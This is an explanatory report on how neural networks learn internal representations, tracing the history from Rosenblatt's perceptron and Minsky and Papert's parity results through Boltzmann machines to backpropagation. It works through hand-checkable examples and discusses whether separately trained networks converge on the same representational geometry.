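# Learned internal representations in neural networks, from connectionism to today, and whether separate networks converge on them

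## What an internal representation is, and two questions about it

A neural network consists of many simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training changes those strengths until the network turns inputs into the desired outputs, for instance a photograph into the name of the animal in it. The training examples specify the inputs and desired outputs, but not what the units in between should do. In many trained networks, these middle units nevertheless come to respond to meaningful features of the task, including features that are not explicit in either the inputs or the target outputs. Researchers call the resulting patterns of activity learned internal representations.

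The subject grew out of connectionism, an attempt within cognitive science to explain mental abilities using neural networks (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Connectionism*). The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton wrote in *Connectionist Learning Procedures* (1989) that a major goal of the field was to find learning procedures that let networks build complex internal representations of their environment. Researchers now study such representations in image and language models far larger than the connectionists could train, and ask whether separately trained networks arrive at the same ones.

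### Units, weights and hidden states

A network has three kinds of units. Input units hold the numbers that describe the current case, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. Output units hold the network's answer. Hidden units lie between them in one or more layers, which are sets of units that compute at the same stage.

Each connection has a weight, which is a positive or negative number. The influence of one unit on another is the sender's activity times the weight, so in an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* an activity of 1 across a weight of 0.02 contributes 0.02. The receiving unit adds up these contributions:

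z = b + w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …

The y's are the activities of the sending units, the w's are the weights, and b is the bias, a constant belonging to the receiving unit. An activation function then turns the total z into the unit's own activity. A linear unit leaves z unchanged. A logistic unit maps z to a value between 0 and 1 using the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so a total of 0.7 becomes about 0.67. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with 0.

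If the connections run only forward, from input to output, then a given set of weights assigns exactly one output to each input. This assignment is the network's input-output mapping, or its function. Training starts from random weights and a collection of inputs with their target outputs, and it works to reduce an error. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, used the sum of squared differences:

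E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

In this formula, y is the actual activity of an output unit, d is its desired activity, and the sum runs over all output units and all training cases. If a unit's desired activity is 1 and its actual activity is 0.7, it adds ½ × 0.3² = 0.045 to the error E. The training procedure computes how E would change with each weight, shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers E, and repeats this many times.

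The formula for the error E does not include the activities of the hidden units, which affect E only through the outputs. Rumelhart and colleagues described hidden units as those whose states are "not specified by the task". Hinton concluded from this that the learning procedure must "(implicitly) decide what the hidden units should represent".

When a network processes an input, the activities of the hidden units in a layer form a list of numbers called the hidden state. A list of two numbers is a point on a plane, and a list of a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A hundred pictures therefore produce a hundred points, some of which may lie closer together than others. The distances or similarities between all the points are the layer's representational geometry for those inputs.

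In a local representation, each concept has its own unit, while in a distributed representation, each concept is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. Hinton warned that this distinction depends on the vocabulary used to name the concepts. A network that spreads "dog" over twenty units is distributed relative to English, but someone could always invent a language with one word for whatever each unit responds to, and the same network would be local relative to that language.

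In this report, an internal representation is a pattern of hidden activity that carries information about the input and that the rest of the network uses. The second condition rules out, for example, a hidden unit that tracks the difference between two inputs but whose only outgoing connection has weight 0. An observer could read the difference perfectly from the unit's activity, but removing the unit would not change the network's output. Philosophers and machine learning researchers dispute whether meeting both conditions is enough for representation in a full sense.

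### Two questions

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams observed in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that a network with no hidden units has no internal representation. It must use the coding that the outside world supplies, and it tends to give similar outputs for inputs that overlap. It therefore cannot do some simple tasks, such as switching on when exactly one of two inputs is on. With enough hidden units, there is always some recoding of the inputs that supports any required mapping. The open question was which hidden layers training would find.

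One question is whether training for correct outputs yields a representational solution, meaning a way of doing the task that works through internal states standing for features of the task. The network might instead memorise cases or rely on a patchwork of shortcuts. Imagine a network that learns to add pairs of digits from 80 of the 100 possible pairs. It might devote one hidden unit to each pair it has seen, or it might develop hidden activity that rises steadily with each digit. Either network would get the 80 training pairs right, so their training error would be the same. Their answers on the other 20 pairs might differ, but even correct answers there would be evidence about outputs, not direct evidence of how the network produces them. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) examines networks that each draw a single image, and finds that conventionally trained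 networks are far more disorganised internally than evolved networks that produce the same image.

The other question is whether separate training runs reach the same solution. Each run begins from its own random weights, so two runs on identical data follow different paths. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, asked whether networks of the same architecture learn similar representations from different random starts, and went on to ask the same about different architectures and different datasets. In what follows, "convergence" means agreement of this kind between separately trained systems. (Engineers also use the word for the settling down of a single training run, which is another matter.)

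Answering yes to one question does not answer the other. Two networks could solve the same task using different meaningful features. For example, one might encode two quantities separately while the other encodes their sum and difference. Finding a feature in one network is therefore not evidence that networks converge. Two networks could also agree closely without representing anything of interest. If every photograph of a cow in the training set shows grass, both may learn the shortcut of responding to green, and their hidden layers would then be very similar. A high similarity score is therefore not evidence that either network has learned the structure of its task.

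### What "the same representation" can mean

Whether two networks agree depends on which differences one is willing to ignore. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, catalogue the changes to a hidden layer that researchers commonly treat as harmless. Together with the strictest and the loosest standards in use, they give roughly this list:

- The same weights. Every connection in one network has the same strength as its counterpart in the other.
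- The same units in another order. Unit 3 of one network does the work of unit 17 of the other. Reordering hidden units along with their connections leaves the output alone for any activation function, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes, and a layer of only ten units has 3,628,800 orderings.
- The same space up to rotation. Turning or mirroring the whole cloud of hidden states lays one network's points on the other's, though no single unit need have a counterpart.
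- The same distances. Any two inputs lie equally far apart in both networks.
- The same space up to any invertible linear map. Stretching and shearing are now allowed too, so long as no information is lost.
- The same nearest neighbours. For each input, the two networks agree on which other inputs lie closest.

These standards can't all be ranked from strictest to loosest. Rotation and equal distances are almost the same standard. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) point out in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* that two sets of hidden states have identical tables of distances exactly when some combination of rotation, reflection and shift brings them together. Equal distances are therefore a stricter standard than a match up to any linear map (setting shifts aside). Agreement on neighbours is also looser than equal distances, but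 in a different way. For example, if one network places three inputs at positions 0, 1 and 3 on a line and another places them at 0, 1 and 100, the nearest neighbours are the same in both, but no linear map takes the first set of positions to the second. Linear maps can also change which inputs are nearest to each other, as the numerical example below shows.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) find that image and language models agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. Whether the models converge therefore depends on whether researchers compare neighbours or distances.

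Allowing any linear map is defensible. If the next layer begins by taking weighted sums, it can undo a stretch in the layer before it, so the network computes what it did before. Kornblith and colleagues thought this standard too generous. When a layer has at least as many units as there are test inputs, an invertible linear map can usually turn any set of hidden states into any other, and every pair of networks then counts as a perfect match. They added that stretching affects training. Gradient descent, the weight-adjusting procedure described above, adapts faster along directions in which the activity varies a lot. With the usual random starting weights, rotating the activity doesn't change the likely course of training, but an arbitrary stretch does. They therefore argued for allowing only rotation and an overall change of size.

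### Why the outputs do not fix the hidden layer

A network's outputs don't determine its hidden activity, as an example small enough to check by hand shows. The network has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two linear hidden units. The first hidden unit copies x1 and the second copies x2. The output unit adds them with weights of 1, so the output is x1 + x2. Multiplying the first hidden unit's incoming weight by 10 and its outgoing weight by 0.1 makes its activity ten times larger but leaves the output unchanged.

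| Input | Hidden state, copying network | Hidden state, rescaled network | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | (1,0) | (10,0) | 1 |
| (0,1) | (0,1) | (0,1) | 1 |
| (1,1) | (1,1) | (10,1) | 2 |

The copying network and the rescaled network give the same output for every input, but the distances between their hidden states differ. In the copying network, the hidden state for (1,1) is at distance 1 from those for (1,0) and (0,1). In the rescaled network, it is at distance 1 from the hidden state for (1,0) and distance 10 from that for (0,1). Someone who looked only at the hidden states would conclude that the rescaled network sorts its inputs mainly by x1. If the second unit were multiplied by 10 instead, the nearest neighbour of (1,1) would be (0,1). The nearest neighbour therefore differs between the two rescaled networks, even though their outputs are always the same and a linear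 map connects their hidden states.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work with the general form of this trick. Let W₁ be the matrix of weights into a linear hidden layer and W₂ the matrix of weights out of it. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the product W₂W₁, and hence the function, unchanged. Q can do more than rescale the units. One choice of Q changes the copying network's hidden units to hold x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, with outgoing weights of 1 and 0. No unit stands for x1 any longer, and the unit holding x1 − x2 has no effect on the output. Conversely, networks with the same hidden states can compute different functions. Keeping the original hidden layer but changing the outgoing weights to 1 and −1 gives a network that subtracts.

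This freedom does not depend on the units being linear. When a ReLU's total input grows tenfold, so does its output, so the same rescaling still works. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to classify handwritten digits, then altered it until its hidden states for 1,024 training images together resembled a picture of two elephants. Its predicted labels on the training set stayed the same.

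### Where agreement could come from

If separate networks do agree in their geometry, correct outputs alone cannot be the reason. Something else must favour some hidden layers over others.

The training procedure is one candidate, particularly if it favours small weights. The squared weights sum to 4 for the copying network and 102.01 for the rescaled one. The smallest possible total for this task is about 2.83, reached by a network whose hidden state depends only on x1 + x2, so that (1,0) and (0,1) produce the same hidden state. Braun and colleagues prove that, in two-layer linear networks, choosing the smallest total fixes the similarities among all the hidden states. Good performance on new data does not fix them. The proof identifies which solutions have this property, but does not establish whether ordinary training reaches one.

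The architecture also limits how much the weights can vary without changing the function. Rescaling, for example, doesn't work with logistic units. A logistic unit with a total input of 0.2 has an activity of about 0.55, and multiplying the input by 10 raises the activity to only 0.88, not 5.5. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) reports that for networks of tanh units, which squeeze their total inputs into the range from −1 to 1, the function determines the weights under certain conditions, apart from the order of the units and their signs. If a network has spare units, the weights can vary in more ways, because it can contain duplicates of a unit or extra units whose effects cancel.

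The training data determine which inputs the network must tell apart. If x1 and x2 were always equal during training, a network that doubled x1 and ignored x2 would do as well as one that added x1 and x2.

Pressure from many tasks is perhaps the most intuitive explanation. If the network in the example must output x1 − x2 as well as x1 + x2, a hidden layer that keeps only the sum is no longer enough, and any two linear hidden units that succeed must be an invertible linear map of the two inputs. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves a broader result of this kind: under certain conditions, models with equivalent behaviour have final hidden layers that match up to an invertible linear map and a shift. But the hidden units can still be rescaled, since multiplying the first by 10 and both of its outgoing weights by 0.1 leaves both outputs unchanged. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026)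 make the corresponding argument for nonlinear networks in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. Harder tasks may admit fewer functions, but larger networks have more ways to implement each function, so if networks grow along with their tasks, the range of possible geometries need not shrink.

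## Networks whose internal features were fixed or designed, 1958–1985

Before 1985, training usually could not change a network's hidden layer, so the question of which hidden layer it would find did not usually arise. Researchers wired the hidden units at random or designed them by hand, and the learning procedure adjusted only the connections from those units to the output.

### The perceptron

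The best-known machine of this kind is the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt (1958) described in *The Perceptron*. Its inputs are the on-off points of an artificial retina. Each association unit receives excitatory and inhibitory connections from a random set of these points, and switches on if its excitation minus its inhibition reaches a fixed threshold. The association units drive response units, which compete until one suppresses the others. Learning changes only the "value" of each association unit, a number that sets how strongly its impulses act on the responses. In the simplest version, a unit's value rises whenever the unit is active, so a stimulus that has produced a response becomes more likely to produce it again.

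Chance therefore determines what each association unit responds to, and training never changes it. This fit Rosenblatt's view that memory consists of new connections. He rejected the theory that the brain stores coded images and suspected that images of stimuli "may never really be recorded at all". He calculated that a few thousand random units would make errors negligible on a simple task such as telling squares from circles.

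The simple perceptron treated two stimuli as similar if they covered the same part of its retina, whatever their shapes. David Rumelhart and David Zipser, in a chapter of Rumelhart and McClelland's *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), quote Rosenblatt's later admission that it generalised poorly to familiar forms in new positions. According to Rosenblatt, a perceptron could learn to name a stimulus's colour if the stimulus was on the left and its shape if it was on the right, but relational tasks such as "name the object left of the square" were generally too difficult.

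### Parity and the order of a problem

Rosenblatt proved that the perceptron's error-correcting procedure finds a correct set of output weights in finite time if one exists. In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, Minsky and Papert (1967) asked when such weights exist. They treated each middle unit as a feature, a yes-or-no test on some of the input points. The machine outputs yes if the weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold. The order of a problem is the smallest k for which the machine can solve it using features that each depend on at most k points.

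Detecting when exactly one of two inputs is on has order 2, meaning that it requires a feature that looks at both inputs. With only single-input features, the machine would switch on when the sum of its inputs, weighted by a and b, exceeds a threshold t. It must stay off when both inputs are off, so t is at least 0. It must switch on for either input alone, so a and b each exceed t. Then a + b exceeds 2t, which is at least t, and the machine wrongly switches on when both inputs are on. Adding the feature x1x2, which is 1 only when both inputs are on, solves the task, because x1 + x2 − 2x1x2 is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise.

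Parity extends this task to any number of inputs. The machine must determine whether the number of active inputs is odd. For four inputs, one solution gives weight 1 to each input, −2 to each pair, 4 to each triple and −8 to the full set of four. The total is 3 − 6 + 4 = 1 when three inputs are active and 4 − 12 + 16 − 8 = 0 when all four are. Without the feature for the full set, the second total would be 8 and the answer would be wrong.

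Minsky and Papert proved that any set of features that can compute parity must include one that depends on all N inputs. Any feature can be rewritten as a weighted sum of tests for whether all the inputs in some set are on, using only the inputs the feature depends on. Parity depends only on how many inputs are on, so averaging the weights over every reordering of the inputs gives a machine that still computes parity and gives all sets of the same size the same weight. If n inputs are on, then n(n − 1)/2 pairs are on, n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples are on, and so forth. The total is therefore a polynomial in n whose degree is at most the size of the largest set. As n runs from 0 to N, the total must switch between "not above zero" and "above zero" N times. This requires a polynomial of degree at least N, so at least one feature must depend on all N inputs.

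Such a feature leaves little for learning to discover. The weights are also a problem, because in a reliable machine of this kind the smallest weight that a set can have doubles with each input added to the set. Minsky and Papert calculated that storing the weights takes more room than storing a list of all the patterns to accept. In the chapter *Linear Separation and Learning* of their book *Perceptrons* (1969), they granted that a perceptron's weights can sometimes summarise its data compactly, but not in general. They argued, in a passage quoted in Liu's *Reading Perceptrons* (2023), that this "strains the idea that the machine is making some kind of abstraction". The objection bears on whether correct outputs imply a representational solution, because a machine can get every parity case right with weights that amount to an inefficient table of answers.

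Some problems that look global have a low order. Deciding whether a figure is convex has order 3 at most, because one only has to check for two points in the figure whose midpoint lies outside it. But deciding whether a figure is all in one piece has no fixed order, because the features must depend on more points as the retina grows.

Networks with hidden units can compute parity without contradicting these theorems. Rumelhart and Zipser note that N hidden threshold units are enough if each receives all N inputs, as are about 3N units with two inputs each if they form several layers. Marvin Minsky later insisted in an online comment that backpropagation, the procedure that eventually trained such layers, refutes none of the theorems, because nearly all of the book is about whether suitable weights exist. Liu explains that in the book's treatment of learning, the hidden units stay fixed and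 only the output unit is trained.

The credit-assignment problem was the obstacle to training hidden units. If an output unit is off when its target is on, the weights into that unit can be raised. But a hidden unit has no target, so the error could come from its incoming weights, its outgoing weights or some other unit altogether. In *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985) blamed this problem for the demise of perceptrons.

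### Associative memories

Other researchers built associative memories, which are networks that store links between patterns. Many of these networks use a version of a rule that the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949, which strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together.

A network with four input units and one output unit illustrates this. Activities are +1 or −1, and the output stands for "likes onions". The experimenter assigns a pattern to each item, as in the table below. To store a fact, the network adds to each weight one quarter of the input activity times the desired output. If the weights start at zero, storing "chimpanzees like onions" gives weights of (¼, ¼, ¼, −¼). Then storing "gorillas do not like onions" changes them to (0, 0, ½, 0).

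| Item | Pattern | Output after the chimpanzee fact | Output after both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | (1, 1, 1, −1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gorilla | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Teapot | (1, −1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |

After learning the first fact, the network also predicts that gorillas like onions, though less strongly, because their pattern resembles the chimpanzee's. It also responds to incomplete cues, still giving 0.75 for a chimpanzee pattern with the last unit set to 0. Learning the second fact moves the knowledge to the third unit, the only one on which the two apes' patterns differ. In *Distributed Representations*, another chapter of the 1986 book, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart also use chimpanzees, gorillas and onions to argue that this kind of generalisation happens automatically when similar items have similar patterns.

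But the experimenter supplied the similarity. The teapot likes onions only because the experimenter gave its third unit the same value as the chimpanzee's. If gorillas had received a pattern unrelated to the chimpanzee's, the first fact would not have affected them. The learning rule changes a pattern's effects but leaves the pattern fixed. Hinton and colleagues acknowledged that changing the pattern is generally much harder, and that choosing one at random would be unwise because it would require large weight changes that disrupt other knowledge.

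### One unit per concept or many

For networks whose internal patterns had to be designed, the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard favoured a local scheme, with one or a few units per concept. According to Ackley and colleagues, they considered how a visual system might pass the concept "wormy apple" to a speech system. Sending coded messages over shared lines would require both systems to learn a common code for every new concept, so Feldman and Ballard preferred private links from "apple" to "apple" and from "worm" to "worm". Ackley and colleagues conceded that local schemes are modular, which makes knowledge easy to add or remove, and that it was hard to see how new distributed patterns could arise by themselves.

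Hinton and colleagues replied that local schemes also have difficulty with new concepts, because they must find a spare unit that already has the right connections. If a million units each connect at random to 10,000 others, the chance that at least one of them connects to six particular units is about one in a million. Feldman and others had proposed routing connections through intermediate units, but this uses several units for each effective link.

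Hinton and colleagues also described a network that used learned weights to link 20 three-letter words to random "meanings" through 20 shared middle units. Removing one middle unit typically made the network slightly less reliable on several words and did not make it lose any single word completely. After they damaged the network with noise and retrained it on most of the words, it also improved on the words left out. A network with a separate unit for each word would not recover in this way.

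Their main argument for efficiency is a calculation about what they called coarse coding. In it, 100 on-off units must encode the position of one dot in a square with sides of length 1. A local scheme divides the square into a 10-by-10 grid with one unit per cell, so a dot moving straight across produces 10 different codes. The coarse scheme gives the units overlapping circular zones of radius r, centred at random points. The code changes every time the dot crosses the edge of a zone. The dot passes through each zone whose centre lies within r of its path, which is about 100 × 2r zones, and crosses the edge of each one twice. A radius of 0.1 therefore gives about 40 changes of code and a radius of 0.2 gives about 80, so larger zones make the combined code more precise even though each unit alone locates the dot less precisely.

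In a space of k dimensions, the relevant centres lie in a tube around the path whose cross-section grows as rᵏ⁻¹. With n units, the accuracy a follows

a ∝ n rᵏ⁻¹

whereas the accuracy of the local scheme grows only as the kth root of n. For a feature with six dimensions, such as the position and orientation of an edge in space, doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵ = 32.

Hinton and colleagues themselves described the limits of this advantage. If several dots fall within the same zones, the code no longer shows which combination of dots is present, so the zones should be no wider than roughly the usual gap between dots. Nearby positions also share most of their active units, so they tend to affect the rest of the network in similar ways. This helps in many spatial tasks but is harmful where neighbouring positions need different treatment. The calculation also assumes that someone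 has already identified the dimensions and placed the zones. It shows which features a designer should want, but they still listed the learning of distributed representations among the central unsolved problems.

### Detectors that organised themselves

In a few systems, features formed without a designer. Rosenblatt tried to make a perceptron sort stimuli into two classes without a teacher, by strengthening whatever response it gave. Rumelhart and Zipser recount that the first version soon put every stimulus into one class, because the larger class received more reinforcement and kept growing. Rosenblatt fixed this by shrinking all the weights slightly at each step. The resulting classes depended more on where a pattern fell on the retina than on its shape.

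Christoph von der Malsburg (1973) and Kunihiko Fukushima (1975) developed networks that used competition between units or had much in common with networks that did. Rumelhart and Zipser studied a simple form of this competitive learning, using a weight rule from von der Malsburg. Each unit's input weights sum to 1. The unit with the largest total input wins, and only the winner learns. Each of its input lines loses a fraction of its weight, and the total lost is divided equally among the active lines. For example, if the winner has four lines of weight 0.25, the fraction is 10% and the first two lines are active, the new weights are 0.275, 0.275, 0.225 and 0.225. Over many patterns, a unit's weights move towards the typical member of the group of patterns it wins, and the unit comes to detect that group.

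These features depend on overlap among the inputs, not on any target output, so they may not suit a given task. In parity, for example, changing any one input value reverses the answer, so grouping by overlap tends to put together patterns that the task must separate. Separate runs can also produce different features. Rumelhart and Zipser note that the grouping depends on the starting weights and the order of the patterns, and that it may keep shifting if the inputs do not fall into clear clusters.

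### The Boltzmann machine

The Boltzmann machine came closer to a general solution. Ackley and colleagues built it from on-off units joined by links that have the same weight in both directions. Some units are visible, meaning that the training data can set them, and the rest are hidden. Every overall state of the network has an energy:

E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

Here s is 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for one that is off, and the sum runs over all linked pairs. Units switch on and off at random, with a bias towards lower energy. A "temperature" sets how strong the bias is, and gradually lowering the temperature helps the network escape poor states. Eventually the network reaches equilibrium, where the probability of each state depends only on its energy and the temperature.

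Learning compares two conditions. In one, the data hold the visible units in place and the network settles around them. In the other, the whole network runs freely. Let pᵢⱼ be how often units i and j are on together in the first condition, and p′ᵢⱼ how often in the second. The rule is

Δwᵢⱼ = ε(pᵢⱼ − p′ᵢⱼ)

where ε sets the size of the step. Ackley and colleagues proved that this reduces the mismatch between the patterns the network produces by itself and those in the data. The rule applies to hidden units as well as visible ones and uses only the behaviour of the two units that a link joins, which solves this form of the credit-assignment problem.

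They tested it on the 4-2-4 encoder, in which two groups of four visible units are connected only through two hidden units. In each training example, one unit in the first group and its counterpart in the second are on. The hidden units must use all four of their joint states (both off, both on, or either one on alone) to transmit which of the four it is. The network found such a code in all 250 runs, after a median of 110 learning cycles and at most 1,810. The visible units first learned to inhibit the others in their group. The hidden units then took on codes, usually with some used twice and others not at all, and resolving these conflicts took the longest. The two groups came to share a code that no one had supplied, which directly answered Feldman and Ballard's worry.

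Every run succeeded, but the task does not determine which code each item gets. The four codes can be assigned to the four items in 24 ways. Many of these differ only by swapping the hidden units or reversing on and off, but three different sets of distances between items remain, because any of the other three items can have the code that differs from the first item's in both units. With three hidden units, the network kept spacing out its codes until no two differed in just one unit. Four codes can meet this condition only if every pair differs in exactly two units, so all these runs ended with the same distances between items. This agreement comes from the spacing of the codes and does not reflect any resemblance among the items, since the encoder task makes all four equally different.

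The Boltzmann machine learned slowly. In each learning cycle of the 4-2-4 encoder, the network had to settle 16 times, so the median run took 1,760 settlings to learn four patterns. With eight items and three hidden units, 16 of 20 runs produced all eight codes within 4,000 cycles, and the other four produced seven. Ackley and colleagues suggested that larger networks would need spare units and tasks with many acceptable solutions. Backpropagation, which followed within a year, trained hidden units without settling.

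## Backpropagation and the first learned representations, 1985–1986

Backpropagation computes how the output error changes with every weight in a network, including the weights into hidden units. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described it in a technical report in September 1985 and in a short *Nature* paper the next year. David Parker and Yann Le Cun had independently developed similar procedures, and Hinton later credited Paul Werbos as well. Rumelhart and colleagues used backpropagation to train several very small networks, then worked out from the weights what the hidden units did.

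### How the procedure works

The calculation starts at the output. For an output unit with activity y and desired activity d, the error is ½(y − d)², which changes with y at the rate y − d. The activity depends on the unit's total input z through the logistic function, whose slope is e⁻ᶻ/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)², or y(1 − y). Multiplying the two rates gives the rate at which the error changes with the unit's total input. Call this rate δ:

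δ = (y − d) × y(1 − y)

A weight w that carries activity x into the unit adds wx to z, so a small change in w changes z by x times that amount. The error therefore changes with w at the rate δx.

A hidden unit has no desired activity, but it affects the error only through the units that receive its output. Suppose it sends its activity y over weights w₁, w₂ and so on to units with rates δ₁, δ₂ and so on. A small increase in y raises their total inputs by w₁, w₂ and so on times as much, so the error changes with y at the rate w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … The hidden unit's own δ is therefore

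δ = y(1 − y) × (w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …)

The same formula gives the δ's for each earlier layer in turn. Each weight then changes by −εδx, where the learning rate ε is a small number that sets the step size. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass.

This calculation would not work with the perceptron's threshold units. Their output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and has zero slope everywhere else, so no δ would pass back through them. The slope of a logistic unit is largest when its activity is 0.5, so the weights change most for units that are not yet firmly on or off.

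Training also has to start from unequal weights. If all the weights began equal, the hidden units in a layer would receive the same δ's and stay identical. Rumelhart and colleagues avoided this by starting with small random weights.

### Exclusive-or, step by step

In the exclusive-or (XOR) task, a network must switch on its output when exactly one of two inputs is on. In one run, Rumelhart and colleagues used a network with one hidden unit and direct connections from the inputs to the output. It learned the task in 558 sweeps through the four input combinations, with a learning rate of 0.5. The hidden unit ended with a bias of 2.2 and a weight of −6.4 from each input. The output unit had a bias of 6.3, a weight of −4.2 from each input and a weight of −9.4 from the hidden unit. The target outputs were 0.1 and 0.9 because a logistic unit can reach 0 or 1 only with infinite weights.

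| Inputs | Hidden total | Hidden activity | Output total | Output activity | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 2.2 | 0.90 | −2.16 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| One on | −4.2 | 0.015 | 1.96 | 0.88 | 0.9 |
| Both on | −10.6 | 0.00002 | −2.10 | 0.11 | 0.1 |

The hidden unit is on only when both inputs are off, and it then switches the output off. When both inputs are on, the direct connections switch the output off.

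A backward pass through the trained network shows how the hidden unit gets its error signal. When only the first input is on, the output is 0.877 and the target is 0.9, so the output unit's δ is −0.023 × 0.877 × 0.123, or about −0.0025. The direct weight from the first input therefore rises by 0.5 × 0.0025, or about 0.0013. The hidden unit's δ is 0.0148 × 0.985 × (−9.4) × (−0.0025), or about 0.00035. This is positive, so more input to the hidden unit would increase the error, and its weight from the first input falls by about 0.00017. The hidden unit lowers an output that is already below its target, so the procedure reduces the hidden unit's activity, even though no one specified a target for that unit. The changes are tiny because the network has nearly finished learning.

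Rumelhart and colleagues had also designed an XOR network by hand. Its hidden unit detects the opposite case, when both inputs are on. Both features solve XOR, and one of their trained networks learned both in a single training run. That network had to copy three inputs to three outputs, or flip all three if a fourth input was on. It treated this "negation" task as three separate XOR problems. Two of its hidden units detected when neither of an XOR problem's two inputs was on, and the third detected when both were on.

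Minsky and Papert had doubted that learning could extend usefully to networks with several layers. One fear was that training would stop at a local minimum, a set of weights that still makes errors even though no small change improves it. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on XOR hundreds of times, and this happened only twice. Both networks had two hidden units and no direct connections, and both stopped at the same local minimum, where the output was 0.5 for two of the four cases.

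### Counting, coding and detecting symmetry

Minsky and Papert had proved that parity needs features that depend on every input. The networks learned to solve it by counting the active inputs. In a network with four inputs and four hidden units, one more hidden unit turned off with each additional active input, giving the hidden patterns 1111, 1011, 1010, 0010 and 0000 for zero to four active inputs. Hidden units of this kind can drive the output through weights of alternating sign, so that their contributions cancel when the number of active inputs is even and leave a remainder when it is odd.

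The hidden layer had only five patterns for the 16 possible inputs. These patterns recorded how many input units were on, which is the information parity requires, but not which ones. This is good evidence that the network solved the problem by representing the count. Its correct answers alone could not have distinguished counting from memorising, because it had trained on all 16 cases.

Different solutions to parity can also agree closely. In the usual solution, as Rumelhart and colleagues describe it, more hidden units come on as more inputs do. In the four-input network, hidden units instead switched off as more inputs came on, and they could have done so in any order. In all these solutions, however, the number of hidden units that differ between two input patterns equals the difference in the number of inputs that are on. The distances between hidden states are therefore the same across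 solutions, provided the hidden units are fully on or off.

The encoder task gives less agreement. Rumelhart and colleagues adapted it from the Boltzmann machine experiments, using eight input units, three hidden units and eight output units. The networks often found an all-or-nothing code, in which every hidden unit is fully on or off, but in many runs they also used intermediate values. The published run assigned these hidden states:

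| Item | Hidden state | Item | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0, 0) | 5 | (0, 1, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 6 | (0.5, 0, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 1, 0) | 7 | (1, 0, 0.5) |
| 4 | (1, 1, 1) | 8 | (0, 0, 0.5) |

No linear map, even combined with a shift, turns an all-or-nothing code into the published one. The states of an all-or-nothing code are the corners of a cube, and each corner has another directly opposite it across the centre. Linear maps and shifts preserve this pairing. The centre of the published code is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so item 2 at (0, 1, 0) would have to be paired with an item at (1, 0, 1), but there is no item there. Two all-or-nothing codes can also differ in the distances between items, because the 40,320 ways to assign eight items to the corners of a cube give 840 different tables of distances.

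In the symmetry task, a network had to decide whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetric about its centre. The researchers were surprised to find that two hidden units were always enough. Each unit gave the two inputs in a mirror-image pair weights of equal size and opposite sign, so the weighted inputs from a symmetric row summed to zero. The hidden units' negative biases then kept them off, and the output unit's positive bias switched it on.

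The sizes of the three pairs of weights were in the ratio 1:2:4. This gives each of the eight possible patterns on one side a different total, so only its mirror image on the other side can cancel it. For example, with weights of 1, 2 and 4 from the outside in, the left half of 110010 contributes 1 + 2 = 3 and the right half contributes −2. The total of 1 switches on a hidden unit, which turns the output off. The second hidden unit has the same weights with their signs reversed, so it switches on when the total is negative.

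The 1985 report and the *Nature* paper by Rumelhart and colleagues show different runs on this task. Both networks learned weights in the ratio 1:2:4, but assigned them to different pairs. From the outside in, the weights were about 3.2, 6.2 and 12.5 in the 1985 run and about 14.2, 3.6 and 7.2 in the *Nature* run. When the pair with the largest weight does not match, it determines which hidden unit responds. So although the two networks share a method and give the same answers, they group the asymmetric rows differently. For example, the rows 101000 and 100100 switch on the same hidden unit in the *Nature* network, where the outermost pair has the largest weight, but different hidden units in the 1985 network, where the innermost pair does.

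### Binary addition and spare units

Training often failed on only one task, adding two two-bit binary numbers. The smallest suitable network has two hidden units, which represent carries. The first comes on when both low-order bits are on. It sends its output to the second, which comes on when at least two of the first carry and the two high-order bits are on.

Training sometimes found essentially this network, but about half the time it used the wrong hidden unit for the low-order bits. Connections between the hidden units ran in only one direction, so if the receiving unit handled the low-order bits, it could not pass the carry to the sending unit. The network still got 15 of the 16 sums right, failing only on 3 + 3, for which it produced 100 (four) instead of 110 (six). The low-order output was easier to learn, so training usually settled which hidden unit would handle the low-order bits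 before the middle output could influence the choice.

Adding one hidden unit always solved the problem. In a published run with three hidden units, one was on when both low-order bits were off, and another was on when the sum was less than two. Rumelhart and colleagues called the third unit's conditions more complex, but their list of hidden patterns shows it on exactly when the sum is less than four. That makes it the opposite of the second carry in the smallest network, while the other two units match neither carry.

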